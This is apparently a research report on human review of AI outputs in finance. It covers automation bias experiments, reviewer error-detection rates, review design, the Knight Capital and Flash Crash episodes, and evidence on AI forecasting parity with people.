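In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third had no AI, a third saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

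The professionals followed neither model closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

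The generic model still influenced the professionals. They had favoured women when working without AI, but with the generic model they discriminated against women and against Italians. Despite the warning, they gave its grades as much weight as the fair model's. They overrode the AI constantly, but no more often when it was biased. The Joint Research Centre's accounts of the project are therefore both true, though they can sound contradictory. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

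In this experiment, "wrong" meant discriminatory, not inaccurate. The generic models predicted performance better than the fair ones (about 92% accuracy against 85%), so a banker who cared only about repayment had no reason to trust the generic models less. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

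Auditors can make the opposite mistake to the analyst's and dismiss a correct warning. Moone (2026), in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports two in-person experiments by Peecher, Stirnkorb, Yamoah and Pietsch with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. The auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill, then worked through a case in which a specialist advised them. According to Illinois CPA Society (2026), which appears to describe the same research, the client's management had proposed an aggressive discount rate for a fair-value estimate. The specialist always pointed this out, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied.

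Auditors who had just written about their weakest skill, often a digital one, severely discounted advice that drew heavily on AI, much more than auditors who had written about their strengths. The case is very close to the 1,667 million example, because a discount rate enters a valuation in the same place as a growth rate. If a second AI system had flagged the 3% as unsupported, an analyst who felt insecure about AI might have dismissed the warning.

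Financial managers can be more receptive to AI than to people. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which managers responded to audit evidence on the value of a patent. Among managers whose companies used AI, the value they accepted was nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person, a difference of about $1.05 million. Because this result measures acceptance rather than accuracy, it doesn't show whether the managers were right to trust the AI or relied on it too much.

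Finance professionals, then, do not uniformly favour the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

### Errors on the surface and errors underneath

Reviewers find some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 US crowdworkers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a statement giving the emissions for a certain year and category "according to the AI". The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted errors modelled on those that language models make. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

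| Planted error | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

The definitions at the bottom of every screen required, for instance, that a figure cover the whole company. A participant could catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but had to understand the definitions to catch the third kind of error. The same difficulty led people to reject correct work. For one table, the AI's figure was right for a technical reason, but only 21% of participants accepted it.

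The 3% growth rate is the same kind of error as those that 31% of participants caught, because it is a plausible number in the right cell and nothing on the page contradicts it.

Errors of this kind make up a growing share of the remaining errors as AI improves. In *MBABench-2.0*, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failed attempts by Claude and GPT agents, but only 52% of those by the weaker Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents. Nearly all the other failures came from faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Suppose reviewers caught these faults as often as Beck and colleagues' participants caught wrong digits, and caught misreading and poor judgement as often as those participants caught breaches of the definitions. They would then correct about 55% of the weaker agents' failures but only 38% of the stronger agents'. This estimate is rough, because the two studies' error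 categories match only loosely and Beck and colleagues' participants were crowdworkers rather than analysts. Still, it gives some reason to expect the correction rate d to fall along with the error rate p, which would make the net value of review shrink faster than if d stayed constant.

### How a reviewer comes to accept 3%

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act mentions it by name. The idea goes back to research on automated aids in the 1990s. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, summarised in the newsletter Less Clicks, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the critical events that the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3%.

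*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Accepting the 3% is an error of commission. The analyst would have made an error of omission if the draft had also failed to mention that the company was about to lose its largest customer, and she had not looked for such news because nothing in the draft prompted her to. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent because there is no false statement in the draft to check.

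Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a recent experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed it came from an AI system rather than a person. The analyst might likewise have questioned a 3% growth rate from a junior colleague but accepted it from software that had processed five years of filings.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees, would have pulled her towards 3% even if she had no special faith in AI. Suppose she reads the filings after the draft, decides that 3% is a little high and changes it to 2.5%. She would have reached 2% had she started from the filings. The valuation falls to 100 / 0.065, or 1,538 million, which is still about 110 million too high, but a log of overrides would record her change as a successful correction.

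An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), suggests that wrong advice can do harm whatever its supposed source. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made decisions significantly worse under either label. This differs from the result with the teachers, and the two together suggest that a firm should not expect much from simply reminding reviewers that the author is a machine, because they will still have its number in mind.

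Fluent text can hide a bad input by justifying it. The draft might explain the 3% with a paragraph on resilient demand and pricing power, but a language model can write that paragraph just as easily for 2%. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026), in *On humans and AI*, found that people facing a financial reporting dilemma followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation but tended to discount it when it did not. Polish is also a poor guide to a document's quality. As the tasks in *MBABench-2.0* got harder, the agents' workbooks stayed complete and well structured, but the financial models inside them were more often wrong.

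More explanation can make an input error harder to find. FCA's *Credit where credit is due* reports an online experiment in which consumers judged algorithm-assisted credit decisions, some based on incorrect data and others on flawed logic. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data the algorithm used helped people challenge flawed logic but made incorrect data harder to spot. The 3% is an incorrect input fed through sound logic, the combination that the list made harder to catch.

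Warning reviewers that an AI makes mistakes does not reliably lead them to catch those mistakes. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals an AI's analyses of marketing data, told them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, and asked them to find the mistakes. They often missed flaws serious enough to affect a decision, including many that they could have spotted without technical knowledge. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports a survey in which 84% of executives trusted AI to be accurate, while 26% said that AI errors had reached the board or an outside audience. The 26% does not measure how often review fails, because nobody knows how many errors reviewers stopped before that point.

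Time pressure makes all of this worse. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Their own participants spent about 55 seconds checking one figure against one table. The investment memos that Luo and colleagues tested contained an average of 54 claims, which would take about 50 minutes to check at that pace. A reviewer with four minutes would have less than five seconds for each claim, which is enough to notice an odd number but not to open a filing.

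Xue and colleagues found that forecasts became less accurate among busy analysts after FactSet added generative AI. Hurry is only part of the problem, because the fall in accuracy was not concentrated in the reports that came out soonest. The reports also contained more conflicting positive and negative signals, and reports with more such conflict had less accurate forecasts. An analyst with one company to cover can work out why one source implies growth of 3% and another 2%, but an analyst revising several companies' forecasts that day may just take the figure in the draft.

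Other evidence on workload is more favourable to AI. In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found that analysts at brokerage firms that had integrated more AI into their work made more accurate forecasts, partly because AI offset decision fatigue and optimism. Neither study assigned AI to analysts at random. The two studies may also cover different uses of AI, since analysts need less attention when a tool takes over a tedious task but more when it finds them additional sources.

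Loss of skill happens over years. An analyst who has built many valuations will probably sense, before checking anything, that permanent growth of 3% is high for a company in a slow market, but someone who has only ever reviewed AI drafts may not. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent help from a language model left knowledge workers feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Beck and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people performed better with AI but were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone.

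EthicAI adds that firms using the same AI suppliers could lose these skills at the same time and discover the loss only when a supplier fails. All this makes the loss of reviewing skill plausible, but measuring it would require testing the same analysts on planted errors before and after a long period of working with AI.

### What carries over to finance professionals

Most of the experiments with planted errors used people who had no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine relied on online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and the few studies that did the same but still found bias found a much weaker effect.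 Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers probably caught fewer errors than financial analysts would have.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers against AI errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

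Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. Crowdworkers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than enthusiasts, but they also rejected more correct figures. The Dutch auditors illustrate the possible harm of rejecting AI-supported advice when it is sound. A fund should therefore staff its reviews with sceptics only if its AI is wrong often enough to justify the false alarms.

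The ranking of errors by how often people catch them seems more likely to carry over to analysts than the exact percentages. Analysts should find any given error more often than crowdworkers do, but they too will find a mistyped figure more easily than an unsupported assumption. The size of that difference is unknown. None of these experiments gave finance professionals a language model's valuation containing a planted error and counted the corrections. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, people corrected real model errors, but the paper does not report how many they missed.

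### Designing a review that can fail a draft

The procedure may be to blame rather than the reviewer. The analyst saw the AI's number first, did not have to open the filings, and could approve the draft with one signature. A better-designed review might have caught the 3%. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine, who want the law to require tests of human oversight, note that people sometimes correct algorithms well, as child welfare experts in the UK did when given erroneous advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

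An analyst could make an independent estimate before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites trials outside finance in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. The analyst would need to estimate only growth, the discount rate and next year's cash flow, because these determine the result.

An early estimate does not guarantee a good final one, however. The executives in the Nvidia experiment all made private forecasts before consulting ChatGPT, and they still moved in the wrong direction. The radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' knee study also read the scans first, and many then kept their wrong answers when the AI was right. A rule for disagreements would probably help. If the analyst's figure is 2% and the draft gives 3%, she should go back to the evidence for each figure rather than defer, insist or settle on 2.5%.

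A source check on key inputs would require the draft to link its growth rate to a passage in a filing or market study, and the reviewer to open that passage. The evidence that this would help is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task oneself, as a link to the right page does. When Virk and Liu laid out an AI's analysis in separate steps, with alternatives for each decision, people became somewhat better at judging it but still often struggled to reason through the steps. Merely showing more analysis may have no effect, since in *From Text to Trust* neither of two ways of presenting a language model's analysis significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

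Reviewers may also miss more errors when rejecting an AI's figure takes more work than approving it. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. These participants let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no change in accuracy. That trade-off might suit routine data entry, but it suits a company purchase badly because a missed error there can cost far more than a false alarm. The fund could even out the work by asking the analyst to cite the supporting passage whether she approves or rejects a growth rate. This is a proposal, as is EthicAI's advice that overriding an AI should not be needlessly laborious.

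Experimenters have shown that planted errors can measure how often reviewers correct mistakes, which ordinary approval records don't show. It is less certain that planted errors also keep reviewers alert. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all wrong for half of their participants and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the next seven. However, the researchers did not tell participants which figures had been wrong, and a firm could give its reviewers that feedback.

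There is also an economic argument for planting errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth £10 and always finds an error if there is one. She receives a payment for each draft and loses it only if a wrong draft gets past her. Skipping the check then costs her the payment with probability p, so she will make the effort only if

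payment ≥ £10 / p

The payment has to be at least £100 per draft if 10% of drafts contain errors, and at least £500 if only 2% do. If the firm planted errors in another 8% of drafts, the reviewer would again see errors in 10% of them, and £100 would be enough.

The calculation assumes that reviewers respond to money, but Beck and colleagues saw no meaningful effect from offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants. The bonus was only 75 pence, so this is weak evidence about analysts' pay. Accountability may work where small bonuses do not. Less Clicks reports that a 2000 follow-up study by Skitka's team found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their decisions. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot mistyped figures will pass the firm's test and still approve the 3%. The firm needs a reliable way to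 remove every planted error before anyone trades on it.

Xue and colleagues recommend limiting how many companies an analyst handles at once, based on observations of busy analysts rather than a trial of such a limit. They also suggest stricter review when the AI finds conflicting evidence, and tools that rank and reconcile signals instead of adding more. A daily cap on drafts would be easy to enforce but crude, since one valuation with a disputed growth rate can take longer than ten routine ones. A fund could instead set a minimum time for checking the inputs that affect the valuation most.

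**Periodic work without AI.** EthicAI proposes regular "AI-off" drills for critical work, along with checks that staff have kept their skills. The proposal is not based on a trial, and the company has an interest in selling assessments. Analysts would spend hours on work that software can draft in minutes, but they would get practice, and the fund would get valuations that no AI draft had influenced. It could compare these with the AI's drafts for the same companies to find out where its analysts still notice things the drafts omit.

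## The case for less human intervention

A firm whose reviewers miss errors can try to improve their reviews or ask for fewer. People who favour fewer reviews argue that reviewers overrule good outputs, are too slow for some decisions, and add less as models improve. These arguments apply to different decisions, so a firm can accept one without the others.

### Overruling a better forecaster

The first problem is algorithm aversion, which here means that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes similar mistakes. In the experiments in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

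Suppose an AI gets 5% of valuations wrong, while a fund's analysts get 10% wrong. The investment committee sees one of the AI's errors, finds it embarrassing and goes back to having analysts draft the valuations. It can now expect twice as many errors. Its reaction would make more sense if nobody knew either error rate, because a bad mistake would then be some evidence that the AI was unreliable.

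In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A firm with a good model might therefore do better to limit overrides than to ban them.

Reluctance to follow a model can be expensive, as it was for most of the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm's loan decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider where employees' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. The experiment compared the algorithm with the whole human process, so it does not show what happens when a person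 can correct the algorithm.

### When lenders' discretion helped

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the effect of letting lenders adjust a model's recommendations. The 428 lenders were companies that sell goods to other businesses and give them time to pay. A neural network (a conventional prediction model, not generative AI) gave each customer a credit score and a recommended credit limit. From the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders could move a slider to raise or lower the limit, and the software told them to adjust it if they had information of their own. The other half's software did not change.

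Payment defaults then fell by 13% more among the lenders with the slider. The benefit depended heavily on the customer:

| Customers | Credit risk with the slider, compared with no slider |
|---|---|
| Private firms with no public accounts or social media | Lower |
| Private firms on social media | No detectable difference |
| Public companies | No detectable difference |
| Firms with many competing lenders | Higher |

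The lenders with the slider made a few large increases and many small cuts, and moved credit towards customers the model rated riskier. They were also more likely to have notes on the customers whose limits they changed most. In one such note, a customer promised to pay eventually because the lender had given it generous terms from the start. A model working from payment records and financial statements would not have that information.

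Lenders may have knowingly accepted the worse results with contested customers. Lenders with the slider also gained more future sales orders, so some of them probably took extra risk to win business. The order figures are totals for each lender, so they don't show whether the contested customers placed those orders. But the model predicted only late payment, and a company may reasonably care about sales too, so an override that looks like a mistake when judged by late payment can still benefit the firm.

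Costello and colleagues followed the results for only two months. The lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommended limits too, so the experiment compares lenders with more and less discretion and does not measure how the model would have performed alone.

According to the presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made the loan decisions at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, until 2020, AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made them with the help of AI recommendations. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the officers added more profit when a decision used more soft information, meaning knowledge that does not fit easily into a database, and less where their own interests could conflict with the lender's.

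People did badly on difficult car loans but well with obscure business customers, probably because the cases were difficult for different reasons. A complex loan comes with many facts, which software combines more consistently than people do. An obscure customer's file is thin, and the lender may know something that is missing from it. Cao and colleagues' comparison of stock analysts with a machine fits this pattern.

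By this standard, the analyst in the valuation example had a good reason to override the 3% growth rate, because the filings supported only 2%. A feeling that 3% was high would have been a weaker reason, though it might have led her to open the filings.

Telling reviewers to trust the AI more would not necessarily help either. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations. The Joint Research Centre's bankers already ignored most of the AI's advice, so encouraging them to question it might have made their decisions worse.

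### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Good judgement is of little use if the damage is done before anyone can act. The usual examples are the Flash Crash of 2010 and the failure of the broker Knight Capital in 2012. Both involved conventional software following fixed instructions, not generative AI.

Knight's software split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 the firm replaced some old code on the eight servers that did this. The old code had a fault: it no longer registered when an order was complete, so it would keep buying or selling indefinitely. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, sets out what happened next:

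| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician installs the new code in stages but misses one of the eight servers. Nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Knight's system starts sending staff e-mails about an error in the old code. It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server begins sending orders without stopping, and senior staff see large positions building up in one account. |
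| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technology staff look for the fault while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven sound servers, which makes those servers run the old code too. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders, after 4 million trades in 154 stocks. |

Knight had received 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and $3.15 billion of short positions that it had not meant to take on. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute of trading. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

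An automatic limit would have acted far faster than Knight's staff. The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to its order system. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within a second. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

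But before the market opened, Knight's staff had 89 minutes to read the e-mails and several days to check the servers. The firm had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not usually review them. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. After trading opened at 9:30, staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and their main attempt at a repair made things worse. Knight therefore needed both automatic limits during trading and a human reviewer beforehand.

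### The Flash Crash, second by second

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, includes the official findings. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official timeline, which centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

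| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic rule halts E-mini trading. |
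| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the fall. |

Duffy (2010) told a US Senate committee on behalf of the exchange that the E-mini's price fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the halt. No person could have assessed the market and stopped trading in that time. The exchange's rule stopped trading because the next trades would have taken the price outside a preset range of six points either way. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through.

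CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said its automatic controls had worked as designed. It noted that the E-mini stopped falling when trading paused, while shares, which had no such safeguard, continued to fall. It credited the pause with helping the recovery. This is a single episode, and the company was defending its own system, but the timing supports its account.

Before the fall began, someone at the fund company had also chosen to have its program follow trading volume and ignore price. The fall in prices increased trading, so the program sold faster. Someone could have set a minimum price at 2:30, when there was no need to react quickly.

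### Speed and valuations

Most valuations are far less urgent than the trading in the Knight and Flash Crash cases, so those cases are no reason to remove the analyst. Buying a company takes weeks or months, and an hour spent checking the growth rate adds almost nothing to that. If the analyst gets only four minutes per draft, that is because her employer has decided how many drafts she must approve.

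The argument is stronger for a fund whose AI revalues 300 holdings every night. Even at ten minutes each, checking them all would take 50 hours, so a team of six analysts could not finish in a normal working day. If the valuations feed straight into an order system, one bad assumption could also trigger many trades before anyone arrives at work.

Still, the fund chose that speed. It could let the AI calculate overnight and hold the orders until late morning, while people check only the largest changes. For a fund that holds shares for years, the delay would usually cost little. A high-frequency trader cannot wait that long, because its profits depend on acting in fractions of a second.

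### Limits in place of case-by-case review

*Illusion of Control*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses Knight and the Flash Crash to argue that human oversight of fast, AI-driven markets is fragile and often illusory. It proposes three automatic safeguards instead: trading halts, limits on the models that people approve in advance, and AI agents that monitor the system and send only ambiguous cases to a person. Some regulators also have doubts about reviewing AI outputs one by one.

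In the fund with 300 holdings, a halt might block all orders if the portfolio's estimated value jumps by more than 5% overnight. A limit might reject any growth rate above 2% that has no cited source. The monitoring agent might send a valuation to an analyst when the filings and the market studies conflict.

The obvious reply is that people still choose the 5%, the 2% and the meaning of "disagree". Their judgement moves to an earlier stage and does not disappear. The choices are also harder than they look. Suppose the investment committee wants an analyst to see every valuation that depends too much on its growth rate. It sets a rule that she must review a valuation if cutting growth by one percentage point would lower the result by more than a certain share. With the formula from the valuation example, that fall is

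fall in value = 1 / (discount rate − growth rate + 1)

with both rates in percentage points. If the committee sets the threshold at 10% and the discount rate is 9%, every company with positive growth exceeds it, and the analyst is back to reviewing almost everything. If the committee chooses 15%, the faulty draft goes through without review, because its fall is 1 / (9 − 3 + 1), or 14.3%. Both thresholds sound reasonable, and the committee would have to test them on past valuations to notice the problem.

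At this earlier stage, the committee can judge growth rates without first seeing an AI's number, and software then applies the resulting limit as strictly to the three-hundredth valuation as to the first. But a mistake in the limit affects every valuation. If the evidence for a company supports 3% growth, a strict cap of 2% would value it at 1,429 million instead of 1,667 million. The fund could allow exceptions, but someone would then have to review those cases individually.

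Escalation also depends on the AI recognising that a case is ambiguous, whereas a cap on growth works even when the AI is confident and wrong. The draft in the example presented its 3% without any sign of doubt. A monitoring agent that read the filings separately might have noticed the conflict, but one that accepted the draft's reasoning would not have escalated it.

People can also approve limits without checking them properly. Knight had a control on order prices, but it did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Knight's staff reviewed its controls periodically but did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Five months before the failure, the chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the rule required. It should have stated that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but it said only that Knight had "processes"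 to comply. He did not notice the error, and apparently neither did the eight senior employees who had signed statements with a similar one. A firm that replaces reviews of individual outputs with approved limits needs to test those limits, for example by feeding faulty orders or valuations through them.

### When AI forecasts as well as people

The remaining argument is that a reviewer can become a net cost when the model's skill improves, as in the net-value example. Forecasting contests give some idea of how quickly AI is catching up with skilled people.

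The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead per question:

| Season | Professionals' lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
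| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead was far from statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Other evidence supports this. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute acknowledges that the comparison is less reliable because its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* and says that language models have not matched superforecasters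 in its own client work. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* he considers it close.

A person can still be useful to an equally accurate AI if the two make different mistakes. Suppose their errors average zero and have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the two forecasts then multiplies the mean squared error of either one by

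(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging reduces the squared error by only about 2% at the correlation of 0.963 that Byun and Wilder found on ForecastBench. It would reduce the error by 39% at the correlation of 0.216 that they found for social-science experiments.

The same approach shows how soon a person stops helping as the AI improves. Even with the best possible weights, her forecast improves the combination only if

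her typical error < the AI's typical error / ρ

where the typical error is the standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.963, she has nothing to add once her errors are about 4% larger than the AI's. With 0.216, she can still help until they are 4.6 times as large. (This assumes that the correlation stays the same as the AI improves, which it may not.) So the case for removing her depends on how much her mistakes overlap with the AI's, and a fund would have to measure that for its own analysts.

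### From forecasting to investing

Some of the contest questions resemble an analyst's work. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as examples how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. An AI that answers such questions well should also be good at estimating next year's cash flow. It is much less clear that it would choose a permanent growth rate well, because nobody can ever score that forecast. Contest organisers also choose the questions, whereas an analyst has to work out for herself that a company's largest customer might leave.

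With listed shares, an investor has to know something that the price does not already reflect. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, most of them from AI systems, for events that people also bet on in prediction markets. The price in such a market works as a probability, and the forecasters could see it. Yet 442 of the 527 sets did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

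The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it. An AI can therefore do well in a forecasting contest while adding no information beyond the market price. This does not justify adding a human reviewer, though, because the superforecasters did not clearly beat the price either. They and one AI system, from the company Cassi AI, came closest to doing so.

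Prediction markets usually involve far less money than stock markets, so beating a share price is probably harder still. Forecasting skill should be worth more when buying a private company, which has no market price to copy. But the lenders in Costello and colleagues' study improved on the model for private companies with little public information, so a fund that removed its analysts from those deals could lose information its AI cannot obtain.

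## Strategic plans and choices that cannot be checked quickly

In the experiment with Spanish shares, each model made 350 predictions in ten months, and the researchers could check them all against market prices. A company's board might make two major strategic decisions a year, such as buying a competitor, entering a new country or setting a five-year capital budget. It then waits years to learn how each one turned out. This makes it much harder to measure whether the AI is accurate and whether directors improve the AI's plans when they review them.

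### Why nobody knows the error rate

By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 140 decisions to distinguish someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is right 60% of the time. A board that makes two decisions a year would need about 70 years to reach that number.

A board also sees only the outcomes of the plans it approves. A fund that declines to buy a listed share can look up its return a month later, but a board that turns down an acquisition never finds out how it would have gone. Suppose an AI proposes 20 plans over ten years and the board approves ten, of which seven succeed. The directors chose well if only two of the rejected plans would have succeeded, but no better than a coin toss if seven would have. The company's records would look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to work out d or w in the net-value formula.

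Approved plans are hard to judge too. Rivals may cut their prices when the company enters their market, so a plan can lose money even if its forecast of total demand was right. An acquisition can fail because managers integrated the two businesses badly, or succeed because they rescued a poor plan.

A board can get some feedback sooner by splitting a plan into claims that can be checked early, such as first-year sales or the share of an acquired company's customers who stay. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure. If so, directors will be left with the parts of a plan where their own performance is hardest to measure.

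### Investors' opinions in place of results

Because results take so long, researchers often measure something else. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used investors' opinions. The researchers took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European startup accelerator, five accepted and five rejected. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of a competing plan. The researchers corrected the spelling and grammar of the entrepreneurs' versions. Then 250 people with investment experience each rated ten plans, seeing either the entrepreneur's or the AI's version of each, without being told which it was.

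On average, the investors rated the AI's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' plans and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The whole advantage in ratings came from the weaker applications, as the AI's plans scored 0.29 standard deviations above the entrepreneurs' plans that the accelerator had rejected and about the same as those it had accepted. The entrepreneurs had done part of the work by choosing the problem, and nobody built the AI's businesses to see whether they would make money.

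In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a startup competition, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the judges' average scores. Csaszar and colleagues report that the AI agreed with the judges more closely than individual judges agreed with each other. That comparison favors the AI, because an average of three to five judges' scores is less erratic than any one judge's score.

A single answer from a model can be very unreliable. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 60 business models each. Language models chose which of two businesses was more likely to succeed, then chose again with the order reversed. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the share of pairs in which a model made the same choice both times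 ranged from 29.9% for GPT-3.5 to 80.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, and also depended on the prompt. Choosing at random would give 50%. GPT-3.5 scored lower because in 70% of pairs it chose the same position twice, regardless of which business was in it.

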